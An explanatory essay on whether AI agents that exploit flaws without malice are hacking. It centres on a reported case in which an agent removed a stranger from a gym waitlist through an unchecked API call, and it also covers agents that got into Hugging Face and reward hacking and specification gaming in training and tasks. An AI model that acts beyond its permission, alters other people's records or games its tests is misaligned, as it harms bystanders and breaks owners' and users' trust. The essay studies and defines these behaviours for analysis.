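# Does an AI system that exploits a flaw without intent to harm count as hacking?

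## The gym-booking case and the terms of the question

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Setting one up is simple. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* describes giving a language model access to tools such as web search and adding a set of instructions. In 2026, several agents doing ordinary errands or taking tests got into computer systems, or changed what was in them, although nobody had asked for an attack. For instance, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber agency, noted in July that OpenAI models taking a test had got into Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use to share their work. News reports called such events hacks. The word usually suggests an intruder who knows he is not allowed in, and often one who means to do damage.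 It is not obvious that either description fits these agents, so whether they hacked anything depends on what hacking requires.

A much smaller case, from a gym in Melbourne, contains most of the difficulty.

### What happened at the gym

On 10 August 2026, Cam Wilson and Rhiannon Hobbins of Australia's ABC News reported on a man they called Andrew. In the BBC report *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates class*, Tidy (2026) gave his full name as Andrew Bird and described the class he wanted as an often overbooked pilates session. Bird was using OpenClaw, a free program that turns a language model into a personal assistant. He ran it on Anthropic's model Claude, and Willison (2026) gives the version as Claude Opus 4.6.

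Bird first asked the agent to book him into a class. Minutes later, it reported a way to book much further ahead than the gym allowed. According to *Autonomous Hack Targets Gym Booking*, the limit apparently existed only on the gym's website. Programs could also send requests directly to the booking system through its application programming interface (API), which did not enforce the limit.

Bird then asked whether the agent could move him to the top of the waitlist for another class later that week, where he was fourth. "The API has zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations," the agent replied. It said it had tested this by removing the first person on the waitlist, which moved Bird up to third.

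Bird told the agent to put the person back on the waitlist, but it could not. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* prints the agent's explanation, which most other coverage left out. The API checked that a request to make a booking or join a waitlist came from the member concerned, and rejected any other with "403 Forbidden", the standard web-server code for a refused request. The API did not run this check on cancellations. An agent working from Bird's account could therefore take a stranger off the list but not add them again, so that person would have to rejoin at the back.

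The agent also apologized in its message and, according to Cyber Daily's *Fitness phreak* (2026), promised to try a "dry-run approach" next time instead of a live call. That means working out what a request would do without sending it.

Finally, Bird had the agent email the company that makes the booking software to disclose the flaw. The agent sent him a draft on WhatsApp, and he approved it. It had not asked anyone to approve the cancellation. The company told the ABC that it does not discuss specific security matters. The Next Web notes that nobody appears to have contacted the person who lost the place.

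### Whether the cancellation came before or after the request

The published accounts disagree on whether the agent cancelled the stranger's place before or after Bird asked about the waitlist. The Next Web puts the cancellation first and attributes this order to the ABC. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that Bird asked to move up, and that the agent then discovered the missing check and used it. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* and Cyber Daily also put the request first. All of these outlets were retelling the ABC's story, so counting how many support each version does not help much.

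The ABC's wording, which the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes in *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), fits both versions and leaves the order of events unsettled. Bird asks whether he can go to the top of the list, and the agent then tells him that it has removed someone "as part of the testing of its capabilities". The agent could equally have run that test in response to the question or have run it earlier and mentioned it only when the question made it relevant. Its remark that Bird had moved up "already" is just as ambiguous.

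The order of events matters because people have used the case to assign blame, and Australian law has not yet settled who is liable. The security researcher Florian Roth argued on X that the story is misleading because Bird had asked for first place when the gym offered no legitimate way to get it. If the cancellation came before Bird's question, the question cannot have prompted it, and Roth's argument fails. If it came afterward, his argument has some force, but asking whether something is possible is not the same as asking for it, and the reported question did not concern other people's bookings. According to The Next Web, Engadget took Bird's side, asking whether he was supposed to request a gym class without any hacking.

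### How far to trust the story

Bird's story is open to doubt. He deleted the blog post that first told it, without explaining why, and told the BBC only that he was unavailable for an interview. Forum readers who found an archived copy of the post thought a language model had drafted it, and one reported that Pangram, a detector of machine-written text, had classed it as AI-generated. They also noticed that the post lacked some of the details in the ABC's story, and that the events had supposedly taken place in April, some four months before the ABC published. A machine-drafted post can still describe real events, so the detector's result is weaker grounds for doubt than the deletion.

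Bird also works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses, and Information Age found that the most upvoted comment in a Reddit discussion of the case dismissed his claims for that reason. A commenter on Schneier's blog pointed out that the ABC's article switches between "weeks" and "months" for how far ahead the agent could book. The same commenter thought the story far-fetched, since the gym would have had to expose its full waitlist and then let the agent pose as anybody. The agent's explanation partly answers this objection. The agent needed no false identity, only a way to refer to the other member's booking and one operation that didn't check whose booking it was, which is a mistake developers do make.

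An experiment makes Bird's account of the early bookings easier to believe. Researchers at the security company Aikido built a simulated gym whose one-week booking limit existed only on the website, and connected an April 2026 build of OpenClaw to Claude Opus 4.6. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* reports that the agent got around the limit in nine of ten conversations, five of them after the user's first message. The software therefore commonly does what Bird describes when it meets such a flaw, but the experiment cannot confirm that his gym had one.

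The story is plausible, but the only public evidence for it is Bird's word and the messages he shared. Its entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, uses the words "alleged" and "reportedly", which seems right. The limited evidence matters less here than it would in court, because an example used to work out what a word means only has to be possible and clear. The case would be a poor basis for any claim about how often agents behave this way.

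### Flaw, exploit and permission

A flaw is a feature or error in a system that allows something its makers did not mean to allow. Security specialists call it a vulnerability. It can be as simple as a check that somebody forgot to write, which was the flaw behind the cancellation. To exploit a flaw is to use it to get a result that the makers did not mean to allow. Finding a flaw is different from exploiting it, and accounts of the early bookings differ on which the agent did. In the ABC passage, the agent reports discovering a way to book weeks ahead, while Cyber Daily says that it had made the bookings. The cancellation is clearer, because the agent itself reported that the request went through.

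Permission is the right to use a system in a given way, granted by someone entitled to grant it. Lawyers call this authorisation. Programmers use the same word for the check their software runs before it carries out a request, but software can carry out a request that nobody permitted. The software at Bird's gym accepted the cancellation, which establishes that no check stopped it, but not whether anyone had granted a right to make it.

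The second half of the definition concerns who may grant permission. Bird could let the agent do anything with his account that he was entitled to do himself, but he could not let it give up a stranger's place in the queue, because that place was not his. Even if he had explicitly ordered the agent to clear the queue, it would not have had permission from the gym or the people waiting.

### Three meanings of "intent"

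Much of the argument over cases like this one turns on the phrase "without intent", and people use it to deny different things.

One kind of intent is intent to act, which means doing something on purpose. A gym member who cancels the wrong booking because her thumb slips lacks this intent. Cyber Daily uses similar language in its headline, where a man "accidentally hacks gym", and in its article, where OpenClaw does so "inadvertently". As far as anyone knows, that description is fair to Bird. It is an odd description of the agent, whose message describes a test carried out on a particular person in the queue. Whatever it would take for software to intend an act, that test was not an accident like the gym member's.

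Someone may instead be denying that whoever did the act knew it was not allowed. Suppose the member sees two bookings on her screen, takes both for her own and cancels one that belongs to somebody else. She meant to cancel it but did not know that she wasn't allowed to. Graham Barlow of TechRadar, quoted by The Next Web, defends agents in this way when he writes that they cheat "because nobody told them what counts as cheating". He accepts that the agents acted on purpose but disputes that they knew their actions were not allowed.

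The third kind of intent is intent to harm, which means aiming to damage someone, either as an end or as a means to something else. "Malice" here means the same thing. "The bot was not malicious. It was helpful," Bird wrote in the blog post, which Tidy quotes. Bird's statement doesn't rule out the other two kinds of intent, because an assistant can help one person by deliberately and knowingly doing something to another that it has no right to do.

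Bird's "not malicious" is also less certain than it sounds, because harm can be a means to an end. A pickpocket may otherwise wish his victim well and still intend to take the wallet. If the agent removed the stranger in order to move Bird up, it used the stranger's loss to benefit Bird, and "not malicious" would need defending. If it was only testing whether the API would accept the request, the loss served no purpose of Bird's and looks more like carelessness. The order of events, which is unsettled, matters again here because a test run before Bird mentioned the waitlist is harder to read as an attempt to move him up it.

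The phrase can also refer to either Bird's intent or the agent's, if it has any, without making clear which. A headline about an accidental hack may therefore be accurate about Bird but not about the software that sent the request. In its notice of 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote of "unapproved modifications" and specified that the user had not explicitly approved the removal.

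### Four candidate conditions for hacking

These distinctions yield four conditions that a definition of hacking might impose. Intent to act is not a separate condition because the first, use of a flaw, already includes it, since a person who sets off a flaw by accident has not used it. A definition that requires more of the four conditions covers fewer cases. The agent hacked the gym if use of a flaw is enough, but it very likely did not if all four conditions are necessary.

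1. **Use of a flaw.** The act gets a result that the system's makers did not mean to allow. The cancellation meets this condition, and so does any booking the agent made beyond the gym's limit.
2. **Lack of permission.** Nobody entitled to allow the act has allowed it. The cancellation meets this one too, unless a missing check amounts to consent. The early bookings are less clear, because a limit that exists only on a website might be a rule of the gym or might just be how somebody designed the page.
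3. **Knowledge of that lack.** Whoever does the act is aware that it is not allowed. The agent's message stated that the API did not check who was cancelling. It is a further step from there to awareness that cancelling a stranger's place was forbidden, and the known messages do not establish whether the agent had met the "403 Forbidden" refusals before the cancellation or only afterwards, when it tried to undo it.
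4. **Intent to harm.** Whoever does the act aims at damage to someone, as an end or as a means. Nobody has suggested that the agent wanted the stranger to miss the class for its own sake. Whether it removed the stranger as a means of moving Bird up depends on what the test was for.

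## What "hacking" means in ordinary speech, computer security and machine learning

### From the model railroad to the break-in

The oldest sense of "hack" in computing requires none of the four conditions. It comes from the Tech Model Railroad Club at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where several members were also early computer users. According to the MIT Alumni Association's *Happy 60th Birthday to the Word "Hack"*, the club's minutes for 5 April 1955 record a request that anyone "working or hacking on the electrical system" turn off the power first to avoid blowing a fuse. Hacking here means tinkering, which requires no flaw, and the members were presumably allowed to work on their own wiring.

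In 1959 Peter Samson, a member of the club, wrote a dictionary of its slang. History of Information's *Peter Samson Adds the Term Hacker to Underground Engineering and Computer Culture* reproduces his entry, in which a hack is "an article or project without constructive end" or one begun on "bad self-advice", and a hacker is someone who makes them. Samson explained in 2005 that he had meant an unorthodox use of technology, the kind engineers usually frown on, and had not meant to suggest either malice or benevolence. One hack that people admired at the time was getting a room-sized computer to play music.

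"Hacker" was also used early on for people who acted without permission. In November 1963 MIT's student newspaper, *The Tech*, reported that "so-called hackers" had tied up all the telephone lines between Harvard and MIT, and had charged long-distance calls to a local radar installation. One method was to connect a PDP-1 computer to the phone system and have it search the lines for an outside dial tone. The word historian Fred Shapiro (2025), in *Antedating of "Hacking" and "Hack"*, points out that this report is about twenty years older than the first examples of the unauthorised-access sense in the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which date from 1982 and 1983. Shapiro once thought the report refuted the common view that "hacker" began as a harmless term, but he backed away from that position when another researcher, Garson O'Toole, found the harmless use in the 1959 dictionary.

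The 1963 callers had no permission and very likely knew it. They seem to have wanted free calls and some fun, and the calls were billed to the radar installation.

By the mid-1980s journalists were using "hacker" for people who broke into computers. Programmers who proudly called themselves hackers objected and preferred "cracker" for intruders. The Jargon File, a glossary that programmers compiled of their own slang, dates "cracker" to about 1985 and describes it as a defence against "journalistic misuse". Its entry for "hacker" lists eight senses, most of them about skill or enthusiasm. The seventh covers people who enjoy the challenge of "creatively overcoming or circumventing limitations". Only the eighth, a "malicious meddler" looking for sensitive information, includes malice, and the editors mark it as deprecated.

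The User Glossary Working Group's *Internet Glossary* (1993), which the internet's standards community issued as RFC 1392, makes the same distinction. It defines a hacker as someone who "delights in having an intimate understanding of the internal workings" of a system, and a cracker as someone who tries to get into computer systems without authorisation. It describes crackers as "often malicious, as opposed to hackers".

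Even the people who wanted a separate word, "cracker", for the vandals did not make malice part of its definition. The Working Group defines a cracker as anyone who attempts access without authorisation, and the Jargon File defines one as someone who "breaks security on a system". The Jargon File adds that any real hacker is expected to have done some "playful cracking" when young, and that an experienced one might still do it for a benign practical reason, such as getting around some security to get work done. This last case closely resembles an AI agent that bypasses a check to finish a task.

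### Current dictionaries and security glossaries

Although programmers objected to calling intruders "hackers", general dictionaries now list both the skilled programmer and the intruder as meanings of the word, with no mark of disapproval against either. Merriam-Webster's entry for "hacker" lists an expert at solving problems with a computer just before a person who "illegally gains access" to a system and sometimes tampers with what is in it. Its entry for "hack" includes illegal access, a creatively improvised solution to a computing problem, and a clever tip, as in lists of productivity hacks.

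Dictionaries differ on what makes the access wrong. In Merriam-Webster's definition it must be illegal, while the *American Heritage Dictionary* uses "illegal or unauthorized". The *Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary* entry for *hack* defines it as secretly finding a way to look at or change information on someone else's computer system "without permission". If hacking is illegal access, then it requires any state of mind that the law requires for the offence, and nobody can apply the word confidently until the legal question is settled. Under the Oxford definition, lack of permission is enough to make the access wrong.

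The Oxford wording also suits the gym case better because it includes "changing information", which describes the cancellation exactly. "Gaining access" is a slightly awkward description of what Bird's agent did, since it worked from an account that he was entitled to use. One of the quotations that illustrate Merriam-Webster's entry contrasts hacks with "insider jobs". "Secretly" is harder to apply. The agent told Bird what it had done and later drafted a report to the software company, but neither the gym nor the stranger knew about the cancellation when it happened. The *Oxford Advanced Learner's Dictionary* entry for the noun *hacking* leaves out secrecy and covers only using computers to get at data in somebody else's system without permission.

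None of these definitions requires malice. Dictionary.com's editors write under *hacker* that the person who gets past security and breaks into a computer does so "often, but not always, with malicious intent". One of their examples is a company that hires hackers to test its own security. Those testers have permission, so in this use the word describes the technique and does not require unauthorised access.

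Security specialists' glossaries are plainer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose glossary many American agencies and companies follow, defines a hacker as an "unauthorized user who attempts to or gains access to an information system". Lack of permission is the only item from the list of four that this definition requires. Someone who signs in, or tries to, with a password found on a sticky note qualifies, whatever their motive and even though no software flaw is involved.

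The *hacker* entry from ATIS, a standards body for the US telecommunications industry, gives five definitions, including that one. Another covers people who break into systems or use them without authorisation, often for amusement and "not necessarily with malicious intent". A third covers the expert who "intentionally gains unauthorized access". This requires intent to act, but it is unclear whether the expert must also know that the access is unauthorised. The loosest covers anyone who uses a computer resource in an unintended way or against an acceptable-use policy. A member who got around a gym's booking limit might well be a hacker under that definition without having broken into anything.

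Recent press usage is similar. In August 2026, Merriam-Webster's examples for "hack" included a CNBC sentence that placed Hugging Face at the center of "a hacking incident". CNBC evidently did not think the word required a malicious intruder. Merriam-Webster adds recent examples automatically, so the sentence is evidence of how journalists write but does not imply the editors' endorsement.

Most of these definitions center on getting into a computer system, or changing what is in it, without permission. This is the narrow sense of hacking. It requires neither a flaw nor malice. It also does not clearly require any particular state of mind, apart from Merriam-Webster's appeal to the law and the one doubtful "intentionally" in ATIS's list.

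### Schneier's definition

The older sense of hacking as ingenuity has also survived, and Schneier has built a general theory on it. In his report *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), he defines a hack as "a clever, unintended exploitation of a system" that subverts the system's rules or norms "at the expense of some other part of that system". Writing later about his book *A Hacker's Mind*, he defines it as "something that the system permits but is unanticipated and unwanted by the designers".

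These versions appear to contradict each other, since in one a hack subverts the rules and in the other the system permits it. In his talk *The Coming AI Hackers*, Schneier resolves most of the contradiction by saying that a hack "follows the rules of the system but subverts its intent". It follows the rules the system actually enforces but defeats the purpose people had in setting them up. This is why he writes in *The Big Idea* (2023) that a hack is a cheat, "but only sort of".

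Schneier's favorite example is the tax code. Like a program, it takes in data about a person's income and puts out the amount owed. Its vulnerabilities are loopholes, its exploits are tax avoidance strategies, and Schneier jokingly calls accountants and tax attorneys its black-hat, or malicious, hackers. *Why AIs Will Become Hackers*, a report of one of his talks, adds an example from professional hockey, where a player began using a stick with a curved blade. In this wide sense, hacking means cleverly using any system's rules in a way its designers did not intend, whether or not anyone breaks into a computer.

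Schneier's definition requires a flaw that the designers failed to foresee, but it doesn't require a lack of permission. The law permits a taxpayer to use a loophole, and the hockey player broke no rule that existed when he picked up the stick. The definition doesn't require malice either, though the hack must leave somebody worse off. *A Hacker's Mind (Book Review)* quotes the book's description of that person as "someone else affected by the system". A hacker can leave someone worse off without wanting to, or without noticing.

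By "unintended", Schneier means that the system's designers did not intend to allow the exploit. It can be a hack whether the exploiter planned it for months, as tax lawyers may do, or had no plan at all. When somebody calls an AI agent's exploit unintended, they could mean that the gym's programmers, Bird or the agent did not intend it, but only the programmers' intent bears on whether it was a hack in Schneier's sense.

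In *When AIs Start Hacking*, from April 2021, Schneier predicted that AI systems would find and exploit weaknesses in social and economic rules as well as in software, and noted that he was "not assuming evil intent". He compared this with Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to recognise an emissions test and behave differently during it. Human engineers who did this would understand that they were cheating. An AI told to maximise performance and pass the test might find the same solution, he argued, and it would be the same hack even if the AI did not understand that it harmed others, broke the law or defeated the purpose of the test.

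More than five years ago, Schneier described the AI as lacking understanding. How well that description fits the agents of 2026 is an empirical question, but the definition does not depend on the answer.

Deciding what the designers intended is a more serious difficulty. One reader of the essay objected that the tax code has no loopholes, because Congress debated and passed everything in it. Another thought the flaws were there on purpose, "bought and paid for" by people who profit from them. If the second reader is right about some clause, a company that uses it is doing what the clause's drafters wanted, which is not a hack on Schneier's terms. Software has fewer authors than the tax code but raises the same problem. Whether the agent's early gym bookings were a hack depends on whether the people who left the limit out of the API meant it to apply there, and nobody has reported asking them.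 The cancellation is an easier case, since it is hard to believe any designer wanted members to delete one another from a waitlist.

Each sense of hacking covers cases that the other doesn't. The curved stick is a hack only in the wide sense. Signing in with a password from a sticky note is a hack only in the narrow sense, because it isn't clever and designers have anticipated it for decades.

### How reward hacking works

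Machine learning researchers use the word "hacking" in another sense. In reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, developers choose a number called the reward, which is meant to go up when the system does what they want. The system tries various actions, and the training procedure adjusts it to make actions that brought more reward more likely. Training produces a policy, a rule that determines what the system does in each situation, or how probable each action is.

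What developers want is often hard to measure, so they reward a proxy, something easier to measure that usually goes along with it. For example, researchers trained a system to play a boat-racing game. They wanted it to complete the course but rewarded it for scoring points. The system learned to steer the boat in circles, collecting bonus items. Training reinforced the circling just as it would have reinforced good steering, because the reward depended only on points.

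Reward hacking may not harm the true goal at first. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments by others in which the proxy reward and the true reward rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed and the proxy kept rising. It also cites a study by Pan and co-workers in which optimising a deliberately imperfect proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

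*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides the cases into two kinds. In the first, the score is badly chosen, and the system gets a high one through valid moves, as the boat did. In the second, the scoring may be reasonable, but the environment contains a glitch or lacks some restriction, and the system bypasses the challenge. Developers have to change what they reward in the first case and repair the environment in the second. The line between the two is fuzzy, however, because the reward and the environment's restrictions together make up the task. In one of Schneier's examples, a simulated runner wins by growing very tall and falling across the finish line. The designers could fix this equally well by rewarding running or by forbidding growth.

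### A formal definition, worked with a gym place

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. Take an environment, a set of policies, and two reward functions, which assign numbers to what happens. Write J for the reward that a policy can expect on average. The two rewards are *hackable* over that set if it contains some pair of policies π and π′ for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

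A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable over a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected proxy reward and lower the expected true reward. Otherwise, they are unhackable over that set.

Suppose an agent is trying to get a member into a full gym class (the numbers here are invented). The proxy reward is 1 if the member gets a place and 0 if not. The agent can wait for somebody to drop out, which works 30% of the time, or remove a stranger's booking and try to take the place, which works 90% of the time. The true reward is the same as the proxy, except that it subtracts 1 for each stranger removed, assuming a stranger's place matters as much as the member's. Removing a stranger therefore has an expected true reward of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. Switching from waiting to removing raises the expected proxy reward from 0.3 to 0.9 but lowers the expected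 true reward from 0.3 to −0.1, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

The table adds a third policy, removing two strangers to be certain of a place, and two lower values for a stranger's loss.

| Policy | Expected proxy | Expected true reward, loss counted as 1 | Loss counted as 0.5 | Loss counted as 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a dropout | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Remove one stranger | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
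| Remove two strangers | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

When a stranger's loss counts for only half, both the proxy and the true reward are higher for removing one person than for waiting. The same is true for any weight below 0.6, so the rewards are unhackable over these two policies alone. Whether the rewards are hackable therefore depends on how much weight the true reward gives to other people, and whoever writes down the true reward chooses that weight. It also depends on the available policies. If the agent can remove two strangers instead of one, the proxy rises from 0.9 to 1.0 while the true reward falls from 0.4 to 0, and the rewards are hackable again.

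The paper's main theorem shows that, over the set of all policies that may choose their actions at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one reward is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. With so many policies available, any other pair has some change of policy that is better by one reward and worse by the other. Over a finite set of policies, there are unhackable pairs that meet neither condition. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a proxy has to meet demanding standards before it is safe to optimise. They say their definition is conservative, though, and a hackable proxy may do no harm if the system optimises it only a little.

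Some researchers find the definition too strict. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, compares a system's behavior with a reference policy, the ordinary behavior that the designers had in mind when they chose the proxy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, since nobody would call it reward hacking to optimise a number unrelated to the goal. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the reference policy would have. If waiting is the reference policy, the two definitions give different results for the last column of the table. Going from one removal to two raises the proxy and lowers the true reward from 0.6 to 0.4, so Skalse and colleagues would count the rewards as hackable. Laidlaw would not call this reward hacking, because 0.4 is still higher than the 0.3 that waiting brings.

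Neither definition depends on what the system believes or wants, or on whether it has beliefs at all. Both use only policies, an environment and two ways of scoring. By "optimising", Skalse and colleagues mean any search that tends to move toward policies with a higher proxy reward. Their opening examples of failed proxies include universities whose admissions officers, presumably knowingly, turned away the best applicants to make the universities look more selective. Another example is an evolved electronic circuit that, with no knowledge of what it was doing, picked up radio signals from nearby computers when it was meant to generate its own.

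The paper's definition does not mention permission either. In its main illustration, an owner wants three rooms cleaned but rewards a household robot only for the attic. The robot might then clean the attic, which it is allowed to enter, and neglect the other two rooms. Reward hacking therefore requires a flaw in a measure, which may have nothing to do with computer security. It does not require malice or a lack of permission.

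### Training rewards and tasks

Researchers also disagree about what "reward hacking" covers. During training, a language model's score is a reward that changes the model. Later, somebody may give the finished model a task with a test attached, and the model may cheat on the test, but that score normally doesn't change the model. Critics objected in 2026 that "reward hacking" has come to mean both exploiting a training reward and gaming a task, and that people switch between the two meanings without noticing.

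A model can exploit a flawed training reward without cheating on tasks, or cheat on tasks without having been trained on a flawed reward. If human raters prefer flattering answers, training will produce a model that flatters, which exploits a badly chosen reward without cheating on any task a user set. Conversely, a model trained on tasks with flawless scoring might learn to be so persistent that it cheats when it later meets a task it cannot do honestly. Catching a model cheating on a task therefore doesn't prove that a faulty training reward taught it to cheat, and fixing the reward might not stop the cheating.

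*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" only for behavior during training, and "deployment-time specification gaming" for a finished model that exploits flaws in its assigned task. The paper tests for the latter in eight settings. In one, the model has to enter data but an item is missing, and it games the task if it makes up an answer instead of leaving the item out or reporting the problem. The paper acknowledges that such behavior may often come from reward hacking in training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), from the same month, instead defines specification gaming as the general failure to respect an instruction's purpose while satisfying its letter, and reward hacking as a related failure that centers on the scoring mechanism, such as the program that runs the tests. *AI Finds A Way* treats the terms as synonyms.

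Some evidence suggests that the distinction matters. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that gave language models text versions of classic safety problems they had not been trained on. The models earned high visible scores but did badly on hidden safety objectives, and training them on the visible score widened the gap. In this experiment, the gaming began before the reward that was supposed to explain it, although earlier training on other tasks may have contributed. Some behavior that looked safe came from misunderstanding the task, so a good result was not always evidence of good judgment.

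The gym case fits the looser use at best. As far as anyone knows, no one was scoring Bird's agent, and what it was rewarded for in training is not public. The formal definition applies only once someone specifies a proxy and a true reward, as the example above did.

### A false score and a break-in

The made-up data entry and the cancelled booking involve different problems. The model that invented an answer was allowed to write in that field, but the answer was false and misled the person who set the task. At the gym, Bird really did move up the list, but the agent had changed a record it had no right to change, which took something from a person who had no part in the task.

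Using "hacking" for both false scores and intrusions can cause confusion in either direction. It can make a false score sound like an intrusion, even when a robot has only cleaned the wrong room. The opposite error seems more serious. "Reward hacking" is a laboratory term for a fault in training or testing, and applying it to a break-in leaves out the system's owner. OpenAI's diagnosis of reward hacking in the agents that got into Hugging Face may be right about why they did it, but whether they hacked Hugging Face depends on what they did to its computers and whether they were allowed to. A sentence from *Fortune*, among Merriam-Webster's automatic examples, distinguishes the two better than much of the technical vocabulary does. It describes the agents looking for ways "to game a hacking evaluation", using "game" for what they were doing to the test and "hacking" for what the test was meant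 to measure.

Using the same word has some merit, because some cases fit both descriptions. Skalse and colleagues count reward tampering as a special case of reward hacking, in which a system corrupts the process that produces its reward, for instance by altering the memory where the reward is stored. This falsifies a score by changing what is stored in a computer, so it is also hacking in the narrow sense if nobody permitted the change. A reader of Schneier's essay recalled a board-game program that placed a piece extremely far away on an unlimited board. Opposing programs ran out of memory trying to represent the position and crashed, which counted as a loss. The move was legal and the win was valid, but the move worked by disabling someone else's software.

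Reward hacking may also make a model more likely to hack in the security sense. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* summarizes experiments in which models trained on minor reward hacks went on to behave harmfully in other ways in some tests, including, in a study by Anthropic, conduct resembling sabotage. If cheating on scores does lead to break-ins, that is a reason to use vocabulary that shows the connection. But to test for a causal link, researchers have to count false scores and break-ins separately, and to count a break-in they need to know whether the agent had permission.

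## Does hacking require access without permission?

In 1988 a graduate student named Robert Tappan Morris released a program that spread by itself across the early internet. He wanted to show how weak the security of the connected computers was, but an appeals court upheld his conviction for unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a police database in exchange for money. His motive was much worse than Morris's, but in 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that he had not broken the CFAA because he had a right to use the database.

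The two cases suggest that hacking differs from other computer use in that it lacks permission, whatever the motive. Most dictionaries and security glossaries support this. What counts as permission is harder to define, because a computer often allows actions that its owner would have refused if asked.

### Permission as whatever the code lets a user do

On the code-based account, a person has permission to do whatever the system's software lets them do. This gives anyone accused of unauthorised access a defense, which the law professor James Grimmelmann phrases as "You say I shouldn't have done it, but the computer said I could!" (quoted in Orin Kerr's *Norms of Computer Trespass*, 2016).

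A good argument for this account is that whoever runs a system controls its code and can forbid something by making it impossible. Users can discover such a limit by running into it, whereas hardly anyone reads written rules. Kerr cites a study in which 1.4% of users read software licence agreements in full, and admits that he doesn't read websites' terms of use. Those terms can also be arbitrary. Kerr argues that if a public website banned left-handed people who enjoy opera, a left-handed opera lover who visited anyway would not deserve arrest. American prosecutors once charged a woman over a false MySpace profile because it broke the site's terms, though MySpace's co-founder had given a false age on his own profile.

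Taken literally, though, the code-based account makes hacking impossible, because the computer allows every successful break-in. A login page works as designed when it admits a thief with a stolen password. In an SQL injection attack, the attacker adds a database command to an ordinary web request, and a badly configured server runs it, but that doesn't mean the attacker had permission.

Supporters can fall back on a narrower definition, in which hacking means getting around a restriction built into the code. Kerr used to defend this definition, but found it surprisingly hard to distinguish getting around a restriction from merely using the system. Telling them apart requires knowing what the restriction was for, which may not be clear from the code alone.

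The narrower version also fails to cover people whom the owner has told to stay out. Robert Steele, a system administrator, had set up a second, "backdoor" account on his employer's network for his work. When he resigned, the company took back his laptop, barred him from the building and had him sign a letter promising not to try to access the network. But it forgot to close the backdoor account, and he kept using it, with no technical barrier to stop him. A federal appeals court ruled that he had no authorisation, which seems clearly right.

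### Permission as what owners and shared norms allow

Kerr's own account begins with trespass on land. New York's law forbids people to enter premises "unlawfully", which it defines as entering without licence or privilege. It doesn't explain what gives anyone a licence, but an explanation is hardly necessary because people already know. They understand that they may enter a shop through an unlocked door during business hours, but not by climbing through an open window or using a door marked "Employees Only". On this norm-based account, permission depends on what the owner has communicated, interpreted using shared understandings of what intrudes on another person's space.

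The account explains the Morris case well. Morris's program got into some computers by guessing passwords and into others through errors in their software. The court observed that he had not used the faulty features "in any way related to their intended function". Kerr compares this to entering through a window.

People share far fewer understandings of this kind online. Craigslist, a site for classified advertisements, sent the company 3Taps a letter telling it to stop copying its listings, and blocked the internet addresses of 3Taps's computers. 3Taps switched to other addresses and carried on. Judge Charles Breyer thought any ordinary person would understand that Craigslist had withdrawn its permission. Kerr disagrees, because people's internet addresses change all the time in normal use. He compares getting around the block to bending your neck to see past someone. Both men reasoned from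 what ordinary users understand, but they reached opposite conclusions.

Public opinion doesn't settle whether hacking requires access without permission. Kerr describes a survey in which Matthew Kugler asked 593 American adults how far various computer users were authorised to do what they did, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very much). Respondents gave only 2.32 to an employee who checked the weather on a work computer for personal reasons. Yet 60% wanted no punishment, and another 32% wanted nothing worse than a parking ticket. People will evidently call something unauthorised without thinking it very wrong, and presumably without thinking it a hack. If lack of permission defines hacking, it must be lack of permission to reach or change something, because breaking a rule about how to use a computer isn't enough.

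Kerr proposes that, until norms settle, courts should choose the best rule, which he thinks is authentication. A system authenticates its users when it makes them prove who they are, usually with a password. Under this rule, a person gets in without permission if the owner requires this proof and the person is neither the user who can give it nor somebody acting for that user. Kerr treats most other obstacles as "speed bumps", which may slow people down, but he doesn't count getting past them as trespass. His examples include terms of use, hard-to-guess web addresses and newspaper paywalls that a reader can reset by clearing the browser's records.

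Kerr's test rests on norms, though it resembles the code-based account. When someone logs in to a website, the site gives their browser a long number, called a login cookie, so they don't have to type the password again. A hard-to-guess web address may also contain a long number. In both cases the browser sends the number and the server returns a page. Kerr would let anyone try the address, but he counts using another person's login cookie as a break-in, because people understand the cookie to be a kind of password and the address to be public. He accepts that one cannot draw this distinction from the technology alone.

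### The gates in Van Buren

Van Buren asked a local man, Andrew Albo, for a loan. Albo recorded the conversation and took the recording to the sheriff's office. The FBI then arranged for Albo to offer Van Buren about $5,000 to look up a licence plate. Van Buren logged in from his patrol car with his own valid credentials and ran the search. He had been trained on the database and knew that his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him, and the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

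The CFAA covers people who access a computer without authorisation and people who use authorised access to obtain or alter information that they are "not entitled so to obtain or alter". Barrett (2021) wrote for the majority in *Van Buren v. United States* that both parts call for a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". A person either can or cannot enter the system, and either can or cannot enter a particular area within it. An employee who may open Folder Y doesn't break this law by opening it for a bad reason, but she does if she gets into Folder X, which is closed to her. Van Buren was allowed to access the licence-plate records he searched, so his motive made no difference.

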